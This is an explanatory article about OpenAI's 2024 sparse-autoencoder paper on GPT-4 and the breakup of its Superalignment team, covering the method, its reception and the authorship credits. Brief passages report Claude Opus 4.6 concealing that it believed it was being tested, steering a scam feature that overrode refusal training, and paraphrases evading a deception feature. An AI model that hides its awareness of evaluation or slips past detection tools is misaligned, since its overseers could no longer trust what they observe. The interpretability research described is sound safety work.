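# OpenAI's June 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper and the end of the Superalignment team

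## The Superalignment team, its interpretability research and the events of May and June 2024

On 6 June 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to find recognisable concepts in the internal activity of GPT-4, one of the company's most capable language models at the time. A footnote credited the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". OpenAI had dissolved that team about three weeks earlier, along with the rest of the Superalignment team, its group for working out how to control AI systems smarter than people, after both of the group's leaders left.

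Within a month, OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and published a large technical study the team had produced. Publishing the study appears to show support for safety research, but breaking up the team appears to show the opposite. The publication is hard to interpret partly because of its timing. The research took months, but releasing it required only a decision, so OpenAI could have published a nearly finished paper in June whether its support for the work was growing, steady or collapsing.

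### The team and its leaders

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they argued that existing methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and that people will not be able to reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, use large amounts of compute (processing power) to scale up its work, and solve the core technical problems within four years. The original plan included interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, as a way to check such a system for "problematic internals" as well as bad behaviour.

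OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years, but insiders later said it had not kept this promise. It also promised to share the results widely, and described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Some safety work at OpenAI therefore continued after the team ended.

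Sutskever seems to have been involved in the team only briefly. In November 2023 he was on the OpenAI board that fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, then publicly expressed regret when the staff rebelled. Altman returned within days and Sutskever left the board. According to some reports, Sutskever still led the team remotely after that, but Kahn's sources denied this, saying he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. If they are right, Leike ran the team alone for about six of its ten months.

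The rift with Altman may be older than the team. RTÉ reported that Sutskever testified in court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". If that year ended with Altman's firing, it began well before July 2023, and Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was already building a case against the chief executive when OpenAI made its pledge.

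### Why neurons are hard to read, and what a sparse autoencoder is for

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical settings that a training process adjusts until the network predicts text well. Engineers design the training process but not the settings, so nobody can look up what a given part of the network does. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the June paper, contrasts neural networks with cars. Engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its components, but a neural network has no such specifications, and interpretability researchers try to work out what its parts do after it has been trained.

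The safety argument for interpretability research is that a model's outputs alone may not show whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. OpenAI's researchers made this argument when the company presented earlier interpretability work in 2023. They hoped eventually to inspect its largest models for such problems before and after deployment.

Interpretability researchers have to inspect a network's activations, a long list of numbers that it produces internally while processing an input. Each neuron is one entry in that list. Anthropic, a rival AI company, explained in May 2024 that studying single neurons fails because each concept, such as Paris or sarcasm, involves many neurons, each of which helps to represent many concepts. The activations are also dense, meaning that nearly every neuron is active to some degree on every input, although only a small fraction of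 all possible concepts can matter to any one passage of text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers use to undo this mixing. They run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations at one point inside it, and train the autoencoder on them. The autoencoder converts each set of activations into a much longer list of units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at a time. It then rebuilds the original activations from those few, and training reduces the error. Because so few latents can be active for any one input, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations most accurately when each latent captures a pattern that recurs across many texts. These patterns often match concepts that people recognise.

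Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it and looking for what they have in common, rather than supplying the concepts in advance. They call the latent a feature if it appears to stand for something. One of OpenAI's examples from GPT-4 is a feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to a dictionary. Neurons combine into features and features into a complete internal state, as letters combine into words and words into sentences.

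Such labels could be misleading, since a latent might accompany a concept without affecting what the model does. Anthropic's researchers tested for this by amplifying features. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Strongly amplifying a feature that normally responded to scam emails led the model to draft one despite its training to refuse. These results are good evidence that at least some features influence the model's behaviour. Anthropic listed understanding how the rest of the network uses those features as work still to be done.

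The method also requires a lot of computation. Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features with its current techniques would take far more computation than training the model had. A shortage of compute would therefore affect a team doing this research more than it would affect safety researchers who work mainly on small models or on theory.

### Research that began before the team

OpenAI's interpretability work began before the Superalignment team existed. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) came out on 9 May 2023, two months before the company announced the team. It describes an attempt to automate the interpretation of single neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, an older and far smaller model, responded to. A model then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and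 the explanation earned a high score if the predictions matched the real activity.

The researchers ran this on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The researchers thought this might be because many neurons represent several distinct concepts, which no short explanation can cover. Leo Gao, later first author on the sparse-autoencoder paper, was already running experiments on "directions", combinations of neurons that might be easier to explain than single neurons. Sparse autoencoders offered a systematic way to look for such combinations.

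The OpenAI Superalignment team's next public result was *Transformer Debugger*, software released on 12 March 2024. It combined automatically written explanations with sparse autoencoders so that a researcher could trace why a small language model had produced one word and not another. William Saunders, who had managed the four people working on it, had already left the company. Posting on the Alignment Forum as William S, he gave his resignation date as 15 February 2024. OpenAI released the sparse-autoencoder paper three months after *Transformer Debugger*, also after the person who managed the work had left.

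Six of the June 2024 paper's nine authors had also co-written the 2023 study of neurons. The paper thus continued a programme that predated both the team and the 20% pledge, so it is only weak evidence that the research depended on the promises of July 2023. For the same reason, the programme could in principle outlast the team.

### The sequence of events

- 14 May 2024: OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, who had overseen the development of GPT-4, would succeed him as chief scientist. Within hours Leike posted two words on X, "I resigned".
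- 16 May: Leike's last working day.
- 17 May: Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts, complaining among other things of a shortage of compute and of safety losing out to products. On the same day, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team.
- 21 May: Anthropic published its own large study of sparse autoencoders, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with features from Claude 3 Sonnet.
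- 28 May: Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee under Altman.
- 4 June: Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asking for protection when they raise concerns about risk. Saunders was among those who signed by name.
- 6 June: OpenAI released the sparse-autoencoder paper with code and a tool for browsing the features. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a blog entry of the same day, pointed out that two of the nine authors had left the company within the past month.

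Accounts of Leike's resignation differ by up to three days, mostly because he announced it, stopped work and gave his reasons on different dates. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, dated the two-word announcement to Tuesday 14 May, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024) gave 15 May. Time zones could explain the difference. Leike wrote on Friday 17 May that the previous day had been his last. Kahn dated the resignation itself to that Friday, which matches Leike's long series of posts but not his announcement. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* placed the resignation earlier in the week and the criticism on Friday. On the public record, Leike resigned before OpenAI broke up the team. His complaints concerned the preceding months, and he did not cite the breakup as a cause.

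It is less clear what "dissolved" meant in practice. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that the team was disbanding and that they would move to other parts of the company. In both accounts, the researchers kept their jobs, but the separate unit with its own leaders disappeared. At the time, it was debatable whether this was bad for the research. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that safety researchers might do better inside the main research organisation than "cloistered" in a group of their own, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

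The new committee's job was to make recommendations on safety and security decisions across OpenAI's projects, while the Superalignment team had done technical research on systems that did not yet exist. The committee was not a replacement for the team, although Fortune described the two as having the same charge.

### Four kinds of support

Researchers in a company depend on it for compute, staff, a place among its priorities and permission to publish. A company can give a line of research plenty of one and little of another, so evidence about its support should be assessed separately for each.

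The size of the experiments in the paper gives a rough minimum for how much compute the researchers had. But the paper includes only experiments that ran, so evidence of requests for compute that managers turned down has to come from people who were there.

An author list includes everyone who contributed substantially to a project, even people who have since left, so it is a poor guide to how many were still working on it when the paper was released. Resignations, reassignments and later publications are better evidence.

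Priority is the hardest to observe from outside, because it becomes visible mainly when two aims compete for the same chips or people. Leike's account and those of Kahn's sources bear on it directly, but Leike had just fallen out with OpenAI's leadership and the sources were anonymous. OpenAI's own statements are also relevant, but the company has a reputation to protect.

The release mostly settles whether OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish. OpenAI released the paper and code under its own name, much as it had promised in July 2023, and listed two departed leaders among the authors. This was probably also the easiest support to give. The researchers had already used the chips and done most of the work, and Anthropic had published comparable results 16 days earlier, so OpenAI had little to lose by publishing and some reason to show that it could do the same. Still, the release is the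 only act of support that certainly came after the team was disbanded.

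## What the paper did and found

By 2024, researchers knew that sparse autoencoders could extract recognisable concepts from small language models, but training large autoencoders on large models was difficult. Gao and colleagues offered a more reliable training method, formulas for how accuracy improves with size, and several tests of the quality of the resulting latents. They ran many of the experiments on GPT-2 small, an openly available model from 2019, and also applied the method to GPT-4.

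### From the L1 penalty to TopK

The autoencoders take their input from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The researchers recorded it at one layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, as later layers should, but not so late that it had specialised in predicting the next word.

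The older design, which Anthropic had used in 2023, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder subtracts an offset from x, multiplies the result by a large table of learned numbers, adds another offset, and sets anything negative to zero (the ReLU operation):

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Each entry in z is the activation of one latent. The decoder turns z back into an estimate of the original activations:

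x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the pattern that one latent contributes, so the estimate is a weighted sum of the active latents' patterns.

Nothing in these two equations keeps the number of active latents small. In the older design, the training loss does that job:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the activations, multiplied by λ, a number that researchers have to tune by trial and error. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but a count changes in whole steps and so gives training no slope to follow. They penalise the total size of the activations instead.

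The substitute penalty makes every active latent's activation too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation z ought to be 5 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 2. Training then minimises (5 − z)² + 2z, which is lowest at z = 4. Lowering z from 5 to 4 adds 1 to the squared error but takes 2 off the penalty.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

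TopK keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. If four latents had values of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 and k were 2, the first two would keep their values and the other two would become zero. The decoder stays the same, and the loss is only the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced this kind of autoencoder in 2013, so what was new was applying it to language models at this scale. TopK also made experiments easier to compare, because researchers could set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produced it.

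To check that shrinkage was real, the researchers took trained autoencoders, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be higher than the encoder's in the older design, but not in TopK autoencoders. But correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so avoiding shrinkage cannot be TopK's only advantage.

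When the autoencoders being compared each had 32,768 latents, with equal numbers active, TopK autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately than the older design and about as accurately as Gated autoencoders, Google DeepMind's alternative method for reducing shrinkage. TopK's advantage over the older design increased with autoencoder size.

### Keeping latents alive

Large autoencoders tend to waste much of their capacity because many latents stop activating during training. A latent that never makes the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so training on the ordinary loss doesn't change it. The researchers called a latent dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a test on GPT-2 small without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died.

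Two remedies produced most of the improvement. For one, the researchers started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responded to the same pattern it contributed to the reconstruction. Anthropic's researchers described the same method around the same time.

They also added an auxiliary loss based on the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂. The training procedure uses the dead latents closest to activating, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct e. It then adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Dead latents can thus become useful by capturing what the live ones miss. The auxiliary loss increased training compute by only about 10%. In the largest autoencoder, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

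### The scaling law

With a stable recipe, the researchers could measure how reconstruction error depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k. They expressed error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activations, so 1 means that the autoencoder is no better than that guess and 0 means a perfect reconstruction. For GPT-4, with natural logarithms, they fitted:

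L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential shrinks as latents are added. The second does not contain n at all, so it sets a floor that no number of latents can get below. At k = 32 the formula gives these values:

| Latents | Error that more latents can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
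| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Only the top row is close to the sizes used to fit the formula. The researchers fitted it to autoencoders trained until their error stopped falling, but they lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent one that far. The 0.30 is therefore an extrapolation, and the values in the last two rows are extrapolated much further.

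According to the formula, halving the removable part of the error at k = 32 takes about 70 times as many latents. This helps to explain why OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

The researchers had not been sure there would be a floor, and were surprised to find one. They suggested that activations might contain noise or other kinds of structure that a few active latents cannot capture. Missing noise would not matter, but if the floor reflects structure, then about a fifth of the baseline error at k = 32 comes from something about the model that an autoencoder of this kind cannot capture at any size. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slightly, to about 0.18 at k = 128.

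Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. The method is therefore harder to apply to the most capable models, which safety researchers most want to inspect.

### GPT-4 and the four tests of quality

For the main demonstration, the researchers trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Some GPT-4 features responded to one concept across several languages, or to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. GPT-2's features were usually simpler. One responded to text inside quotation marks and made closing marks more likely.

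Neither hand-picked examples nor accurate reconstruction proves that an autoencoder is good. The researchers pointed out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by memorising it and would reveal nothing. They therefore tested quality in four other ways.

To measure downstream loss, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and tested how well the model still predicted text. The modified model did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Earlier studies had usually compared the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and on that scale the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. The researchers thought that scale was misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction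 looks excellent by comparison.

Bushnaq (2024) made the same criticism of the whole field in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. He estimated that inserting one of the best current autoencoders usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute, and that tracing a computation through several layers would require inserting several autoencoders. Leo Gao replied that he basically agreed, and that explainability mattered as well as reconstruction. The 10% figure is one of the paper's more candid results and a serious limitation, because the lost abilities may be the ones that distinguish GPT-4 from a model trained with much less compute.

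**Recovery of known features.** The researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a passage's sentiment or language, and found the single latent that best predicted the answers to each. In GPT-2 small, TopK latents generally did better than those of the older design, and both did much better than individual entries in the residual stream. In GPT-4, the scores rose over the course of training, although the autoencoder was not trained on the tasks. The test took little compute, but it was noisy and relied on researchers knowing which concepts a model should contain.

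**Explainability.** A latent can seem easier to explain than it is. In the 2023 study of neurons, OpenAI's researchers had found a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored highly, because it caught all the real cases and the scoring method barely penalized false ones. Gao and colleagues wanted explanations that were both complete and precise. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a simpler program that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns with gaps. These descriptions caught over one and a half times as many of the true activations for TopK latents as for latents of the older design, with only slightly lower precision.

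The researchers then ran GPT-2 small using only the values that these descriptions predicted for each latent. In the best case, it predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous word. That is a weak baseline, and the descriptions left most of what the autoencoder had captured unexplained, partly because they cannot express anything much more complex than a phrase.

**Sparsity of effects.** If a latent stands for one thing, removing it should change only a few of the model's predictions. The researchers removed latents from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over possible next words. By their measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream.

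Three of the four tests compare autoencoders with one another or with individual residual-stream entries, and larger autoencoders generally did better on them. Raising k, which allows more active latents, made the latents harder to describe with word patterns, but improved the recovery of known features and made effects more concentrated. These trends broke down in GPT-2 small when k reached 512, close to the 768 numbers in its residual stream, because many latents were then active much of the time and sparsity was mostly lost.

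### Limits, and the comparison with Anthropic

The researchers acknowledged that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not match a single clear concept. They thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this. OpenAI's blog post added that researchers had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. This is a more basic problem, because without such a check it is hard to know whether greater scale has fixed anything.

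Every experiment used passages of only 64 tokens, a few dozen words. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4's more interesting behaviour may need far longer contexts. Each autoencoder also covered only one layer, so it could identify the features present there but not show how earlier layers had produced them or what later layers did with them. TopK also gives every token the same number of active latents, although some words surely carry more information than others.

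Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in the largest autoencoder from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's largest autoencoder had fewer than half as many latents, but about 15 million were alive. The OpenAI team used Anthropic's definition of a dead latent, so the counts are roughly comparable, and by this measure OpenAI's method was clearly more efficient.

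These results don't show whether OpenAI's features were better than Anthropic's, because the autoencoders were trained on different models and neither company could test its method on the other's models. Anthropic also gave stronger evidence that features influence a model's behaviour, by amplifying them in Claude. Gao and colleagues tried something similar on GPT-2 small. Forcing a profanity feature to negative values made the model swear much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. OpenAI's paper did, however, give other researchers a better account than Anthropic's of how to train and measure autoencoders.

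### Reception and later standing

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, chose Gao and colleagues' paper for an oral presentation in April 2025. Only a small share of accepted papers are chosen for one.

TopK became a standard tool. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) still credits OpenAI's paper with improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies a TopK rule even to autoencoders trained without one. Researchers also took up the measurement problems the paper had raised. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a common set of tests and applied them to hundreds of openly available autoencoders.

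Later research found weaknesses that the 2024 tests could not have caught. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives evidence against many researchers' hope that a large enough autoencoder would converge on a unique, complete list of a model's basic concepts. Moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one showed that the smaller one had missed information, and applying another autoencoder to the latents themselves showed that many could be broken down further. The 16 million latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder are therefore not a count of GPT-4's concepts. The researchers chose that number, and a different choice would have divided the same activations differently.

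*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces a weakness of TopK to its cutoff. A feature may look clear in the passages that activate it most strongly, yet stop activating when someone rewords a passage without changing its meaning. This happens mostly to rare features whose values lie near the boundary between the k-th largest latent and the next. Features can become less reliable as an autoencoder grows, even while its reconstruction improves. A rare feature for deception would be of little use in safety work if a paraphrase could switch it off.

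An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately but recover concepts poorly. In experiments where the researchers already knew which concepts to look for, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that ordinary TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations well but matched the known concepts less closely than autoencoders trained with those concepts as a guide. This is unsurprising, but for a model like GPT-4 nobody has a known set of concepts to train with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to say how effective the method is.

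Two of the largest interpretability teams changed direction. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning and models acting as agents, both far removed from the 64-token passages on which OpenAI had trained its autoencoders.

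Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that its team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but had spent the past year shifting towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Both reasons make inspecting activations more urgent, so the change reflects a judgement about which methods will help soon rather than a retreat from interpretability. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

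Sparse autoencoders now have competitors, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that also compresses activations and rebuilds them, but uses ordinary text instead of a list of latents. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Readers therefore no longer have to guess what a latent means from the passages that activate it. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

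A more radical challenge came from Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata thinks most such mixtures are related meanings that grew out of one another. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

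In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative activity were counted separately. The 2023 project had found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis.

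If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were a resource-intensive solution to a problem that mostly did not exist. The June 2024 paper cannot settle the matter, because its comparisons used entries of the residual stream, whereas Cammarata studies the neurons inside the layers that write to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave Cammarata's view some support in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that individual neurons in open models could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished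 designs. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing a possible acquisition of, or partnership with, Goodfire.

The quality of the Superalignment team's science and the method's reputation since 2024 are both poor guides to whether OpenAI gave the team the support it needed. A company can generously fund research that later loses favour, and a team short of chips can still produce a paper good enough for an oral presentation at ICLR.

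## What the author list, acknowledgments and dates in the paper show

The sparse-autoencoder paper describes what each of its nine authors did, acknowledges the people who helped, and includes dates in its reference list. These details make it fairly clear who did the work and when. The acknowledgments also contain the paper's only direct statement that someone at OpenAI backed the project after Sutskever and Leike had left.

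### Who did the work

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" lists Leo Gao as the primary contributor and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu as core research contributors. An appendix describes what each author did.

| Author, in printed order | Contribution according to the appendix |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Wrote the training code and basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments, ran most of the experiments on scaling and design, and designed the test that looks for known features |
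| Tom Dupré la Tour | Studied shrinkage, built and trained two rival kinds of autoencoder for comparison, and helped refine the scaling laws |
| Henk Tillman | Worked on explaining latents, on collecting activations, and on finding interesting features, including safety-related ones |
| Gabriel Goh | Suggested TopK and advised on training |
| Rajan Troll | Advised on training, scaling and computer systems |
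| Alec Radford | Suggested including a floor in the scaling law and advised on training, scaling and the known-features test |
| Ilya Sutskever | With Leike, "managed and led the Superalignment team" |
| Jan Leike | With Sutskever, "managed and led the Superalignment team" |
| Jeffrey Wu | Managed the core researchers, studied the effects of removing latents, and wrote the code for the feature-browsing website |

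By this account, four people on a Superalignment team of about 25 did nearly all the hands-on work. Gao did an especially large share, since he wrote the code that the others relied on for their GPT-4 experiments. Finishing the paper in June probably depended more on these four staying at OpenAI than on who led the team.

The entries for Goh and Radford are short but cover two of the paper's main ideas, the TopK rule and the floor in the scaling law. Radford was the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. The appendix does not identify which authors belonged to the Superalignment team. If some of them worked elsewhere in the company, the team could get useful advice from senior colleagues without needing many extra resources.

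The sentence about Sutskever and Leike is the only entry about the team rather than the project, and it mentions no experiment, idea or advice. Yet two people who contributed ideas or hands-on work are not authors. Cathy Yeh worked with Wu on finding features relevant to safety, and Carroll Wainwright supplied an early idea and code for grouping latents, which Dupré la Tour developed further. The appendix mentions them only in the entries for Wu and Dupré la Tour. Their contributions may have been small, but the contrast suggests that seniority, as well as work on the project, influenced who became an author.

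OpenAI's blog post about the paper credits people differently. It names only Wu, Gao, Dupré la Tour and Tillman as authors and puts Sutskever and Leike under acknowledgments, along with others including Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four named authors are exactly the four whom the paper marks as primary or core contributors, which is enough to explain the difference. Sutskever and Leike had just left OpenAI, one of them after criticising it in public, but their placement need not be a demotion. The post also puts Goh, Troll and Radford under acknowledgments, and Radford still worked at the company.

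### Why the paper names people who had left

Machine learning has no single rule about who counts as an author, and the researchers on a project usually decide among themselves. By custom, whoever did most of the work comes first and a supervisor often comes last. Heads of a research group commonly appear near the end, even if they ran none of the experiments. The June paper follows this custom closely, listing Gao first and Sutskever, Leike and Wu at the end.

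Medical journals are stricter, and many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the text, approved the final version, and accepted responsibility for it. The committee recommends thanking people who only supervised the research group in the acknowledgments, not listing them as authors.

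Judged by the appendix alone, neither Sutskever nor Leike would meet the ICMJE's first condition. Leike has the better case because the acknowledgments also thank him and six others, but not Sutskever, for "many discussions about autoencoders and their applications". The researchers were still working on the text after both leaders had left, and the paper does not indicate whether either of them saw the finished version. Being listed as an author is weaker evidence of final approval in machine learning than in medical journals.

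Under either set of customs, researchers keep credit for work they did at a company after they leave. All nine authors are listed under OpenAI because researchers normally give the institution where they did the work. Removing Leike from the list would have been unusual and would have needed an explanation.

The interpretability researchers had credited people this way before. Their 2023 study of neurons, published before the Superalignment team existed, ended its author list with Sutskever, Leike, Wu and William Saunders. The credits for *Transformer Debugger* include Saunders, who had already left OpenAI.

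Other OpenAI papers from the same summer also list Leike as an author. The company announced *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) on 27 June, six weeks after his last day, and he is the last of its six authors. It is about CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in computer code written by ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI released in July, also lists Leike among its six authors. It is about training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

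OpenAI thus published at least three papers naming Leike in the two months after he resigned. Each reported work done while he was in charge of alignment, and OpenAI would probably have listed him even if it resented his criticism, because omitting him would have caused further embarrassment. The papers were therefore not necessarily a gesture towards him or safety research.

The paper lists Sutskever and Leike side by side, but the author list shows equally little about what they thought of their former employer. In his farewell message, Sutskever expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial". Three days later, Leike wrote that safety had lost out to products. The blogger thezvi reproduced Sutskever's message and Leike's posts in *OpenAI: Exodus*.

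### How much Sutskever had to do with it

Sutskever's credit is harder to assess than Leike's. Kahn reported that Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources denied that Sutskever had directed the team remotely. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, wrote that Sutskever "seemed to disappear" and that many people wondered whether he had been ousted.

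The appendix is compatible with these reports, since it gives no dates and Sutskever led the team for roughly its first four months. In the acknowledgments, Gao and colleagues thank both leaders for "creating the research environment which made this work possible", which would be a natural way to thank someone who had helped set up the team and then stopped taking part in its work. Because the next sentence refers to the two leaders' "departure" as if it were a single event, a reader who knew nothing else would probably assume that Sutskever had led the team until May, although the researchers did not write that.

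Other credits from the period are consistent with what Kahn's sources said. Sutskever was an author of the 2023 study of neurons, but the March 2024 credits for *Transformer Debugger* include Leike and not him. The critic paper and the prover-verifier paper also list Leike but not Sutskever. Since projects under the two leaders did not always credit both, Sutskever's name on the June paper was not an automatic courtesy.

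He may have contributed to the autoencoder project before November 2023 in ways the appendix does not describe. Or the interpretability researchers may have repeated the credit they gave him the year before, with the three names at the end in the same order. The second explanation seems more likely, because the appendix is specific about everyone else, down to who suggested a single term in a formula. Either way, his name is not evidence that the team still had a cofounder arguing for it in early 2024, when, according to most of Kahn's sources, computing power had become harder to get.

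### When the researchers did the work

Gao and colleagues do not say when the project started, but it was presumably under way by mid-February 2024. They thank Saunders, who resigned at that time, for an early version of the tool for viewing autoencoder features.

Experiments continued into the spring. Dupré la Tour built and trained Gated autoencoders, a method that Google DeepMind published in late April 2024, to compare them with TopK, trying five penalty strengths and three learning rates on GPT-2 small. For the comparisons on GPT-4, the researchers trained the older type of autoencoder with adjustments that Anthropic had published in an April update. Unless they had heard about these methods privately, they ran both sets of experiments in roughly the last six weeks before the paper came out. They may have run some of them after OpenAI dissolved the team, but the paper does not give enough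 information to tell.

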